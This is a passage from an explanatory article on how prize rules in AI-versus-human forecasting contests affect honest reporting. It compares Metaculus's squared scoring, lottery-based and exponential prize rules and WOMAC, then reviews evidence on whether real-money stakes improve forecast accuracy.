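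Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the later coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and an honest, calibrated one says 50%. Whichever way the hidden coin fell, the forecaster who leans the right way expects a log score of −0.64 per flip, the calibrated one −0.69, and the one who leans the wrong way −0.87. The calibrated forecaster therefore always has the second-best expected score. They finish first about 14% of the time with ten flips and only about 4% with a hundred. When all the questions depend on the same hidden event, adding questions lowers the honest forecaster's chance of winning.

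Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models behave like this, partly because their answers to related questions are not very consistent. A developer could still write the assumption into a bot's instructions. The same result can arise by accident when an organiser tests many models with different biases. The model that happened to be overconfident in the right direction tends to come first, and its score overstates its skill.

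Metaculus reduces the weight of questions that it judges to be highly correlated with others in the same tournament. This reduces the gain from making the same gamble on several related questions, provided that the organiser notices they are related. Metaculus called correlation an "unsolved and thorny problem" in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, which proposed the weights for its bot contests.

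### Several bots, one headline

A developer with two bots can have one assume a Republican win and the other a Democratic win, then publicise whichever bot turns out to be right. Landgraf's second entry gave him a similar advantage.

Entering several bots improves a developer's chance of winning, even if all the bots forecast honestly. Suppose ten bots are equally good, and luck moves each one's average score by about 2 points, independently of the others. The top scorer will on average appear about 3 points better than it really is. Bots built on the same model share much of their luck, which reduces the effect, but comparisons of many similar bots still produce odd winners. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, which shared one prompt. The bot using GPT-5.1 came first with 11.32 points, while the one using the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.62, though their confidence intervals overlapped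 widely.

Metaculus' general rules disqualify anyone who enters a competition twice, and its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user. That limit applies more clearly to prizes than to the publicity from a high place. Two bots carrying the name of the start-up Preseen finished second and fifth that season, and two good entries give a company two chances of a high place, whatever its intentions. This affects the comparison between the bot team and the Pros less, because Metaculus picks the team on different questions from the ones it scores.

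### How Metaculus turns scores into prizes

Many contests pay fixed amounts by rank. One earlier Metaculus contest offered $7,500 for first place in one of its categories and $5,000 for second, so a tiny difference in score could be worth $2,500. Since March 2024, new Metaculus tournaments have used a smoother rule. Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores, counting zero for any question they skip, and ranks entrants by the total. Entrants with a positive total get a share of the prize pool proportional to the square of that total, and those with a negative total get nothing. For recent tournaments, Metaculus also drops prizes below $50 and gives the money to higher scorers.

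In the Metaculus announcement *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain gives an example with a $1,000 prize pool and 30 questions. The table leaves out two entrants with negative totals, who win nothing.

| Entrant | Total peer score | Total squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages +40 on all 30 questions | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | $762 |
| Equally good, but joins halfway | 600 | 360,000 | $190 |
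| Averages +10 on all 30 questions | 300 | 90,000 | $48 |

The previous formula used the exponential of the score and came close to winner-take-all. In some tournaments, one person won over 90% of the money. Metaculus also considered making shares proportional to the unsquared total score, but found that this gave everyone a very small prize. According to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, the best forecaster in past tournaments would have received an average of 21% of the pool under the squared rule, compared with 41% under the old one, while the top ten together would have received 73% instead of 61%.

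Ranking by total instead of average makes it harder to win by luck on a handful of questions. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch answered only 51 questions and winstonBot answered 137. Their averages would have put both in the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st. Ranking by average would also reward entrants for picking their questions. Ranking by total removes most of that incentive, since entrants gain from every question on which they expect to beat the field.

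The total score therefore rewards participation as well as accuracy, which helped a simple Metaculus bot place 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup. Squaring the total strengthens the effect, because an entrant who answers half the questions wins only about a quarter as much prize money as one who answers all of them equally well.

### How large is the distortion?

Metaculus describes its method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The claim can be checked with a little algebra. If an entrant's total has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected value of its square is

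$$\mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The second term rewards volatility, but it becomes small relative to $\mu$ as the number of independent questions increases. This is because $\mu$ grows in proportion to the number of questions and $\sigma$ only in proportion to its square root.

The spring 2026 results indicate roughly how large the distortion is. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, had a total of 5,442, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 540, so the volatility term is only 1% of the whole. If a bot in that position believed the probability of an event was 70% and its rivals reported 60%, its most profitable report would be about 70.2%. For a weaker bot that expected a total of 900, it would be about 71%. These calculations ignore the entrant's effect on the size of the other shares and assume independent questions. If one event drives most of the answers, $\sigma$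 grows as fast as $\mu$ and the distortion does not shrink.

Entrants who expect a negative total, however, win nothing by forecasting honestly, so they have nothing to lose by gambling. Peer scores sum to zero on each question, so some entrants will always be in this position unless everyone ties. Their gambles do little harm to a combined forecast that uses only the ten best bots, but they add noise to the leaderboard.

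The stronger evidence of distortion comes from contests with few questions or prizes for a few top places. The *Predict Scoring FAQ* from Cleaning the Glass, a basketball statistics site, reports that users who had answered 0% or 100% filled the top of its leaderboard, which required five completed questions to qualify. Landgraf's estimates suggest a sizeable gain from distortion in a contest with hundreds of entrants. Sempere and Lawsen argued in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments, under the old formula, encouraged people to distort their probabilities to win prizes.

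Monroe and colleagues, however, conjecture that with enough questions the highest score will usually still identify one of the best forecasters, even if the forecasts are distorted. Sempere says that people on Metaculus frown on pursuing rank at the expense of accuracy, though he wrote when cash prizes there were still fairly new. The developer of GreeneiBot2, a winning bot, says that it combines several runs for each forecast. This reduces volatility, so at least one winner did not obviously rely on gambling.

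For AI companies, publicity may be a stronger incentive than prize money, and it is much less evenly spread. Under the squared formula, GreeneiBot2's first-place total was worth only about 6% more than the second-place total, and tenth place was worth almost half as much as first. Metaculus says bots cannot win prizes in the Metaculus Cup, yet the news agency AFP reported it when AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup. A start-up selling forecasts may therefore still face something close to a winner-take-all contest, even when the organiser's prize formula is nearly proper.

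## Which prize rules make honest forecasting pay, and what do they cost?

Prizes for the top score distort forecasts because only an entrant's rank matters. An organiser can fix this by paying entrants for every point, or by converting points into chances of winning a single prize. A more recent proposal keeps the prize for the best score but scores entrants against a less noisy target than the outcome. These fixes require more money or more questions, or leave more of the result to luck.

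### Paying for every point

The simplest rule that rewards honest forecasting is to pay a fixed rate per point, say $1, which the organiser announces before the contest. An entrant's score on each question is 1 minus the squared gap between their forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 points if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so an entrant who wants to maximise their average winnings should report what they believe. The log score does not work here because it has no lower limit, and the organiser cannot pay anyone a negative amount.

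Splitting a fixed pool in proportion to points instead lets the organiser know the total cost in advance, but Witkowski and colleagues show that it brings back the incentive to misreport. In their example, an entrant believes an event has a 50% chance, and the only rival reports 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores no points and the entrant takes the whole pool, whether they reported 50% or 80%. Their forecast therefore affects their prize only if the event happens, so they gain by reporting a higher probability. Reporting 50% earns an average of 71% of the pool, and reporting 80% earns 74%. The problem shrinks when the organiser splits the pool on totals over hundreds of independent questions, because one question then barely changes the number of points awarded.

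When a contest pays by the point, the payments are small. If Metaculus had paid this way in spring 2026, and all 173 bots had answered all 297 questions, its $50,000 pool would have covered at most 97 cents per forecast. A bot that always said 50% would have earned about $217 over the season, and a good one with an average Brier score of 0.10 would have earned about $260. Exaggerating a 70% belief to 75% would have cost a bot a quarter of a cent per forecast on average.

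To make that difference in skill worth $1,000, Metaculus would have to pay about $22 a point. The season would then cost close to $1 million if the bots' Brier scores averaged 0.15, while Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prize money for a whole year at $175,000. Most of the extra money would require no skill to earn, since a forecaster who always says 50% gets three quarters of the maximum. Developers could enter several such bots to collect the payments.

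The organiser could spend less by paying only for points above what a 50% forecast earns, but some entrants would then owe money. If the organiser forgives these debts, entrants who expect to finish below zero lose nothing by gambling. Metaculus' current rule already has this problem.

Paying everyone also gives up the publicity that one large prize attracts, so Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize and reward entrants with chances of winning it.

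### A lottery on every question

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with one prize can make honesty strictly the best policy only if it picks the winner partly at random. With a single yes/no question and the rivals' forecasts held fixed, an entrant's forecast in a contest without a random draw can only determine whether they win on yes, on no, on both or on neither. There are infinitely many probabilities to report but only these four possibilities, so many different reports must have the same effect. Someone who believes 70% therefore cannot always have a reason to prefer reporting 70% to every other answer. Adding questions adds possibilities, but their number stays finite, so the same argument applies.

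Their solution is to hold a lottery on each question. If there are $n$ entrants, entrant $i$ wins the lottery with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the entrant's points on the question (1 minus the squared gap, as before) and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average points of everyone else. All the entrants start with an equal chance, which rises if they do better than the others and falls if they do worse. The probabilities always add up to 1, and none can be negative because points run from 0 to 1.

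Suppose one entrant reports 80%, another reports 60%, and the event happens. The first earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 points and the second earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The first entrant's chance of winning the lottery is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.84) = 56%, and the second's is 44%. If the event had not happened, the first would have earned 0.36 points and the second 0.64, and the first entrant's chance would have been 36%.

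An entrant who believes 80% therefore expects to win with probability 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 52%. Reporting 90% lowers this to 51.5%, and reporting 100% lowers it to 50%. Under a prize for the top score, the entrant would expect an 80% chance of winning with any report above 60%.

Honesty is optimal because an entrant's chance of winning rises linearly with their own proper score, which is the only part of the formula they control. This holds even if an entrant thinks the rivals know more. It also holds for risk-averse entrants, since with a single prize everyone prefers a higher chance of winning it. However, the incentive is weak in a large field. With $n$ entrants, reporting $r$ when the belief is $q$ lowers the chance of winning by $(r-q)^2/n$. With 173 entrants, reporting 90% when the belief is 70% lowers that chance by about 1 in 4,300.

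There are two ways to combine the lotteries when a contest has many questions. One is to average each entrant's chances over all the questions and hold a single draw. Honest forecasting is then the best strategy even when the questions depend on the same event, but no entrant's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of entrants. The best of 173 bots would win at most 1.2% of the time, however many questions it answered.

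In the other version, the organiser holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random. Better forecasters win more lotteries on average, so the best one becomes almost certain to take the prize as the number of questions grows. The organiser can also rank everyone by lotteries won and award several prizes. Questions can resolve at different times, as long as the organiser draws no winners until all the forecasts are in.

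The proof that this version rewards honest forecasting depends on what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence, meaning that nothing an entrant learns about one question, including how rivals answered it, should change their beliefs about another. An extra lottery win changes the result only when the entrant is level with the leader or close to it. If the questions are independent, being in that position gives no information about how the remaining question will resolve. But suppose an entrant has given high probabilities to ten events that depend on a Republican victory. They will mostly be in contention if the Republican wins, so they can improve their chance of winning by answering the eleventh question as if a Republican victory were more likely than they believe. The distortion may be small when the links between questions are weak, but nobody has proved this.

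### The price of the lotteries

The lotteries add a lot of luck. Suppose ten honest entrants answer 300 questions, and the best one's average Brier score is 0.05 better than that of each of the others. This is a large lead, since the gap between superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.02. The best entrant can expect to win 31.5 lotteries, and each of the others 29.8, but luck typically moves these numbers up or down by about 5. The best entrant therefore has only about a 15% chance of taking the prize, compared with 10% if the organiser picked the winner at random.

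Witkowski and colleagues prove that the best entrant wins with probability at least $\pi$ if the number of questions $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2(n-1)^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2(n-1)}{1-\pi},$$

where $\Delta$ is the best entrant's lead in average points. For ten entrants, a lead of 0.05 and a 90% chance, this comes to about 340,000 questions. The formula gives a number that is certain to be enough, not the smallest one that would do. A normal approximation puts the actual requirement nearer 29,000, which is still about a hundred FutureEval seasons.

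It is hard to do much better while keeping honest forecasting the best strategy. For one question and two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, any honest rule that gives the more accurate entrant a higher chance than theirs does must sometimes favour the less accurate one. They also prove that no honest rule of this kind can always favour the entrant with the better expected log score. Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so an organiser could rescale its log scores to run from 0 to 1. But the lowest possible score is so far below ordinary ones that typical differences would become very small. In the example above, the entrant who said 80% would have a 52% chance of winning the lottery instead of 56%.

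### Raising the odds with the total score

Another approach gives up an exact incentive for honesty to reduce the role of luck. It comes from online learning, the study of how to make repeated decisions while learning from the results. A standard method in that field is to follow several advisers at once and give more weight to those with better records. Rafael Frongillo and co-authors turned this into a prize rule in 2021, and *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extended it to linked questions.

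The organiser adds up each entrant's points over all the questions to get a total $S_i$, then holds a single draw in which entrant $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{\eta S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta S_j}}.$$

$\eta$ determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. When it is 0, everyone has the same chance, and when it is very large, the top scorer almost always wins. With $\eta$ = 0.01, an entrant who leads a rival by 100 points is 2.7 times as likely to win as that rival.

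A small $\eta$ keeps entrants nearly honest because no single question changes the odds by much. Over such a small range, an entrant's chance of winning is nearly linear in their score, and linearity is what makes honest reporting optimal in the event lotteries. When questions are independent, any report more than 4$\eta$ from an entrant's belief is a mistake, because some other report gives them a better chance of winning whatever their rivals do. Entrants should therefore stay within 4 percentage points of their beliefs when $\eta$ = 0.01, but the bound widens to 40 points, which is almost useless, when $\eta$ = 0.1.

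Those figures cover the worst case, and ordinary cases are much better. Suppose an entrant in a large field believes an event has a 70% chance, and the rivals report 60%. By the formula above, the entrant's best report is about 70.04% with $\eta$ = 0.01 and 70.4% with $\eta$ = 0.1. An organiser might reasonably choose a larger $\eta$ than the guarantee justifies. Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping the low scorers before the draw, which should allow a higher $\eta$.

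The guarantee also depends on entrants not changing their beliefs when they learn what their rivals think. Witkowski and colleagues show why this matters with a different prize rule, under which honest reporting is optimal given the same assumption. In their example, an expert who believes 80% does best by reporting 84% when competing against three less accurate forecasters whose reports still carry some information. Their event lotteries do not have this weakness.

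The main advantage of the 2021 rule is that it needs fewer questions in large contests. According to Frongillo and colleagues, the number needed to pick a nearly best forecaster from a field of $n$ grows with $n \log n$ under the event lotteries but only with $\log n$ under their rule. Doubling the field therefore more than doubles the number of questions needed under the lotteries but increases it only slightly under the 2021 rule.

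With ten entrants, one of them ahead by 0.05, the 2021 rule with $\eta$ = 0.01 needs about 9,000 questions to give the best entrant a 90% chance of winning, compared with 29,000 for the lotteries. With 173 entrants, it needs about 15,000, while the lotteries need over a million. But the lotteries do better at realistic sizes. After 300 questions, the best of ten entrants has a 15% chance under the lotteries and 11% under the 2021 rule, and the chances are equal at around 3,000 questions. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 would lift the 2021 rule's chance after 300 questions to about 33%, but would make its guarantee too weak to be of much use.

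Linked questions further increase the number of questions needed. Frongillo and colleagues let each question depend strongly on a limited group of others and only weakly on the rest. In US House elections, for example, races in the same state move together and a national swing affects every race slightly. They prove that entrants remain nearly honest, but the number of questions the guarantee requires grows with the square of the group's size, so groups of five require 25 times as many. No rule can help when every question depends on the same event, since the organiser then effectively observes only one outcome.

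### Scoring against the best of the crowd

The random draws above make gambling less attractive by adding more luck. In *WOMAC* ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead try to remove luck from the scores.

If an event had a 5% chance and happened, a forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88 despite being almost right about the probability. Under WOMAC, the organiser instead compares the 6% with an estimate of the true probability based on the other entrants' forecasts. If that estimate is 4%, the penalty is only 0.0004.

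To score one entrant on one question, the organiser sets aside that entrant's forecasts and that question. They rank the other entrants by their Brier scores on the remaining questions, take roughly the top 5%, and average those entrants' forecasts on the question set aside. The penalty is the squared difference between the scored entrant's forecast and this average. The entrant with the lowest total penalty across all questions wins. The same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner.

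Srinivasan and colleagues prove two results, neither about this procedure itself. One concerns an ideal contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities and scores entrants against them. In that contest, each entrant does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. This guarantee is weaker than that of the event lotteries, which holds whatever rivals do. The result also requires independent questions and errors that are independent between entrants and symmetric around the truth. These conditions suit forecasts on an unlimited scale better than probabilities, which stop at 0% and 100%.

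The other result is that a less noisy target gives the best entrant a higher chance of winning, so the contest needs fewer questions. The entrants determine whether the average of the top 5% is a less noisy target than the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues say that WOMAC's incentives are too complex to analyse directly, so nobody has proved that it makes entrants honest.

The researchers tested how well WOMAC identifies skill on two past contests. The 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten had 50 questions and 1,683 people who had answered all of them. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had 58 questions after filtering and 304 people who had answered at least half of them. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of 5 to 40 questions, scored everyone by WOMAC and by the ordinary Brier score, and checked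 which score better predicted the Brier score on ten other questions.

WOMAC predicted better in both contests, though by less in the second. Its advantage narrowed as the number of questions grew, as expected, because luck matters less in a longer contest. Neither changing the share of top forecasters in the average nor cutting the field from 1,683 people to 100 made much difference.

This is good evidence that WOMAC gets more information out of a short contest, but it doesn't show how WOMAC affects incentives. Forecasters in both contests expected the organisers to score them against what happened, so they had no reason to guess what the top forecasters would say. Srinivasan and colleagues think such guessing is unlikely to be a problem, because the organiser selects the top group by its accuracy on real outcomes.

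That protects against a crowd of weak forecasters, but not against a strong group that shares a blind spot. Suppose the top forecasters all say 60% and one entrant has good reasons to believe 90%. Under WOMAC, that entrant's penalty is 0.09 for reporting honestly and zero for copying the group. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting honestly and 0.18 for copying. WOMAC penalises entrants who know something the others do not, and an organiser should want their forecasts most.

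The risk is greater in contests between AI systems and people. The top 5% of 173 bots is about nine bots, and many of them probably run on the same few models. On the Chinese unemployment question, the Pros said 6% and the bots 62%, and the rate did exceed 18%. A top group of bots would have penalised the Pros by 0.31, but a top group of Pros would have penalised the bots by the same amount, so the result would have depended on who had done better on other questions.

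### The four rules compared

The table uses the same example of ten honest entrants, with the best one ahead by 0.05. For the two rules without a draw, it assumes that the best score wins and that two entrants' Brier scores on the same question typically differ by about 0.2. The figures are rough calculations, not results from real contests.

| Rule | Honesty | Best entrant's chance after 300 questions | Questions for a 90% chance |
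|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per point | Exact for entrants who maximise average earnings | Over 99%, if the organiser names the top scorer | About 70 |
| Event lotteries | Exact if questions are independent | About 15% | About 29,000 |
| Frongillo's rule, $\eta$ = 0.01 | Within 4 percentage points | About 11% | About 9,000 |
| WOMAC | Not proved | Probably similar to the top score | Probably fewer than 70 |

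The figures for payment per point make that rule look slightly better than it is, because naming a top scorer is itself a prize and brings back the incentive to gamble. The example also makes every rule look better than it would in practice. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that none of the top ten bots in spring 2026 scored clearly above the others, so even an ordinary ranking could not reliably identify the best one.

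Entrants would probably object to the draws. A developer who spent months on the best bot would usually lose to a worse one, and would have to trust that the organiser had run the draw fairly. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is an important reason why organisers still award prizes to the top scorer. As far as they knew in 2025, no major competition had used either the event lotteries or Frongillo's rule. WOMAC avoids the draw, but an entrant could forecast the outcome correctly and still lose points for disagreeing with rivals. Payment per point is the easiest rule to explain and accept, but it offers nobody a large prize.

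None of the main contests between AI systems and humans uses any of the four rules. ForecastBench ranks systems by difficulty-adjusted scores. Metaculus uses its squared formula unless a contest's page says otherwise. The unsquared version it rejected would have been closer to payment per point.

Metaculus has little reason to switch to event lotteries for its main bot tournament. They would remove the small distortion in its present rule but leave the choice of winner mostly to chance. Companies would also still have an incentive to seek publicity, because they could advertise a high place on the scores. To remove that incentive, the organiser would have to rank entrants by lotteries won and keep the ordinary scores private.

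Monroe and colleagues suggest the cheaper measure of revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants cannot tell whether they are far enough behind to gamble or far enough ahead to hedge.

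## Do higher stakes make forecasts more accurate?

A scoring rule that rewards honest reporting does not make anyone work harder. An entrant can truthfully report a belief that took thirty seconds to form, so an organiser who wants well-informed forecasts may also have to pay for the research behind them.

Paying forecasters per point rewards research very little. At $1 a point, a forecaster who discovers that an event that looked 50% likely is really 70% likely earns an extra 4 cents on average. In a real-money market where each contract pays $1 if the event happens, a trader who makes the same discovery gains an average of 20 cents on each contract bought at 50 cents, or $200 on a thousand, as long as other people keep selling at that price. Many economists therefore expected real-money markets to forecast better than play-money ones.

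### A season of American football

In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested whether higher stakes make forecasts more accurate, using 208 National Football League games played between September and December 2003. Traders on TradeSports, a betting exchange based in Ireland, deposited their own money. NewsFutures, which Servan-Schreiber ran, gave its traders free play money, and more if they ran low. Each month, the players with the most play money could bid for a few real prizes, worth a few hundred dollars. The researchers recorded the last price on each exchange before noon on the day of each game, without telling the traders.

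The two markets were almost equally accurate. TradeSports had a Brier score of 0.219 and NewsFutures 0.218, and their average log scores were identical to three decimal places. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest that used a proper scoring rule. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th against 1,947 people. The average of those people's forecasts ranked 39th.

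Real money probably added little or no accuracy on these 208 games. The two markets tied, though by the published standard errors, one could have been better by about 0.03 in Brier score without the study detecting it. But those errors treat the markets as unrelated, when they were pricing the same games and typically differed by only 3.4 percentage points. Comparing them game by game would reduce the margin to roughly 0.006, which is small next to the 0.02 that separated superforecasters from the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025.

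### Share prices, politics and films

Football is a favourable case for play money, because the press covers every team and bookmakers publish their odds. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) describes a follow-up by E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz, who also found no significant difference between real-money and play-money markets on North American team sports. But in that study, real-money markets were significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day. They also did better on a small set of other events, including political ones.

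Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that public odds help traders in both kinds of market to price team games, while on other subjects people with good information trade where they can profit from it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other events they studied included tennis and golf, for which bookmakers also publish odds. Still, the questions in contests between AI and humans are mostly about politics, economics and similar subjects, so they resemble the events on which real money did better.

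Gruca and colleagues looked for the same advantage in box-office forecasts for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. They compared the Iowa Electronic Market, where traders can invest up to $500 of real money, with the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online play-money game with more than 1.5 million registered players. The play-money forecasts missed by 31% on average and the real-money forecasts by 41%, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Two films, *The Fountain* and *Tears of the Sun*, account for two thirds of the difference.

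This is a weak test of stakes because many of the Iowa traders had very little at stake. In nine of the 19 markets, all the traders were business students whose instructors gave them a $5 or $10 account and required them to make at least two trades as coursework. Gruca and colleagues suggest that people playing with someone else's money may also have taken more risks.

*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) compares real-money and play-money contracts on a single platform, iPredict, so differences between websites can't affect the comparison. Across all 44,169 trading observations, the play-money contracts were slightly but not significantly more accurate. Among contracts on the same events, the real-money ones were significantly more accurate. The results most likely differ because the play-money contracts covered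 easier events overall.

### What money adds and what it distorts

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money has two effects on accuracy, which may cancel out. It gives traders a reason to look for information and to bet more when they are more confident. But it also gives the most influence to people who can afford large bets, and many of them became rich for reasons other than forecasting skill, such as inheritance. In a play-money market, the only way to become rich is to forecast well. The most successful NewsFutures traders had up to 20,000 times the starting allowance, so they could move prices far more than a newcomer could.

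Rosenbloom and Notz drew the opposite conclusion from a similar argument. In their view, losing traders run out of money and leave a real-money market but stay in a play-money one. NewsFutures kept them by topping up anyone whose balance fell too low.

The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, had no lasting improvement in accuracy from 1999 to 2002, although it should have improved if play money gradually moves to the best forecasters. Gruca and colleagues studied more than 500 films that it had priced and found that its average error in forecasting opening weekends was 37% in 1999, 30% in 2000, 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002. Its membership grew from 350,000 in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003, and they think the newcomers may have offset the influence of the experienced traders. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

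Influence can be concentrated in real-money markets too. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that 3% of traders on Polymarket, a large real-money market, produce its accuracy, while the majority in effect fund it with their losses. Real-money markets may therefore need poor forecasters to reward good ones. A contest between bots and professionals has few poor forecasters, so an organiser would have to fund the rewards.

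### Platforms that ask different questions

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a much larger analysis in PNAS, previously a preprint called *The knowability of the future*. It covers about a million forecasts from four platforms over ten years. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus asks people to state probabilities. The forecasts were well calibrated overall and on each type of platform, despite some biases by subject, so people can evidently produce calibrated forecasts without risking money.

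Calibration is a low bar, though, because it requires no discrimination. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts in the PNAS data were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and later gains in accuracy came mostly from better discrimination. If stakes improve forecasts by paying for research, the effect should appear mainly in discrimination, which a calibration chart does not measure.

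*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) uses Brier scores, which reflect discrimination. Hypermind is a play-money market that gives all traders the same starting balance and no refills. The report appears on the company's own website, so it is a self-evaluation. The Polymarket and Kalshi scores come from Brier.fyi, an independent project that selected markets with close counterparts on other platforms.

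| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Play, with cash prizes | Real | Real |
| Markets scored | 1,141 | 259 | 183 |
| Brier score on its own mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Brier score reweighted to Hypermind's mix | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

The last row shows what each platform would score if its topics appeared in the same proportions as Hypermind's. That adjustment alone improves Kalshi's score by 0.048. Differences within each topic could easily account for the remaining gap of 0.032 between Hypermind and Kalshi. Most of Hypermind's questions run for months or years, the platforms covered different periods, and the wording of similar questions varied. Kalshi's adjusted score is also fragile, because economic questions make up only about 13 of its 183 markets (7%) but get 21% of the weight.

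Servan-Schreiber acknowledges most of these problems and concludes only that Hypermind is "very likely in the same ballpark". Still, the result makes it unlikely that an open market needs large personal stakes to forecast reasonably well. It does not show that money is irrelevant, because Hypermind has given its best traders €72,000 in cash over 12 years, an average of about €63 per market.

Real-money platforms also differ greatly. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 38,058 finance markets on Kalshi and 2,648 on Polymarket, and describes sports as dominating Kalshi's trading volume. More than 40% of Polymarket's markets fall into a miscellaneous group that includes celebrity events and internet jokes. One platform could score better than another because of its stakes, its topics, how long its questions stay open, or the people it attracts.

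Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on identical questions about interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.135 against 0.159, and did better on 76% of the 1,756 days compared. Many of those days concern the same few meetings, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,756 separate questions would. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result. Even with identical questions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, because the superforecasters were selected for skill and the market is open to almost anyone. The result suggests that selection can make up for the absence of bets, but it can't show how well the same superforecasters would do with money at risk.

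### Adding money without changing the questions

A clean test would randomly assign forecasters from a single pool to different payments and give them all the same questions at the same time. Market data rarely come close to this, because people choose where to put their money. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) finds no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate, but notes that the most popular questions may also be unusually easy or hard.

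Decker gets around this by using changes in stakes that come from luck. Suppose two Polymarket traders bet on opposite sides of the presidential election, and one also bets on New York weather while the other also bets on basketball. Traders tend to spend their winnings on the kinds of markets they already use, so if the first trader wins, more money flows into weather markets for a reason unrelated to how predictable the weather is. Decker tracks many such windfalls and subtracts the extra money each market could have expected on average, which leaves only the part due to chance.

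The extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. This fits the view that market prices already reflect most of what traders know, so giving the same people more to spend adds little. The result is weaker evidence on whether money attracts better forecasters. Decker thinks it possible, even probable, that people who expect a larger market invest in better algorithms, an effect that would take longer to appear.

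Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of payment from the effect of who chooses to take part. Gruca and colleagues cite research, beginning with the psychologist Sidney Siegel's in 1961, that shows benefits from paying participants. They doubt that these benefits carry over to forecasting, because much of this research used tasks in which success depends largely on effort, while success in a market may depend more on having the right information.

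The 2003 film *Tears of the Sun* illustrates this. Shortly before its release, the Iowa market put the chance that it would gross more than $60 million in its first four weeks at 87%. It grossed $41 million. A trader who had known this could have bought the winning contract for about 3 cents and received $1. Despite this large reward, the limits on who could trade may have kept out anyone who knew better, and a larger prize would not have given the existing traders better information.

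### Whose stakes matter when a bot forecasts?

In a contest between AI systems and people, higher stakes can affect the Pros, the developers of the bots and, perhaps, the models themselves.

Higher pay mostly affects how much time Pros spend forecasting. They were chosen for their records, so a bonus is unlikely to make them much more skilled, but it could persuade them to spend an extra hour on a difficult question. If organisers pay too little for that hour, the bots will look better than they are. The risk is greater when the human forecasters are volunteers, who have to fit dozens of questions around their jobs.

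Developers can use money to improve accuracy more directly than human forecasters can. They can run a model more times, buy better news searches, use several models instead of one or spend longer testing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the prize. In spring 2026, spending $1 per question would have cost a developer roughly as much as an equal share of Metaculus' prize pool. A developer with no hope of finishing near the top had little financial reason to spend that much, although publicity or curiosity may have been reason enough.

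Trading can pay far more than tournament prizes. The founder of one start-up told Astral Codex Ten that his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Losing traders seldom volunteer their results, so one such story is weak evidence about typical returns. But even a small chance of profits on that scale would justify spending much more on research than a tournament prize would. A company with a profitable system also has a reason to keep it private, so the bots in public contests may not be the best that exist.

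An AI model has no money of its own and gains nothing if its developer wins. The nearest equivalent to a stake is training the model on past questions and rewarding accurate probabilities, because this changes the model itself. Telling a model in its prompt that it has money at risk changes only its input, though this could still affect its answers, since prompts affect much of what models do.

### Models betting invented money

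*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether higher stakes make forecasts more accurate, using an invented currency called LLMCoin. Six AI models first answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether a given number is prime. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted whether each answer was correct. They saw the question and a short anonymous description of each answering model, but not its answer.

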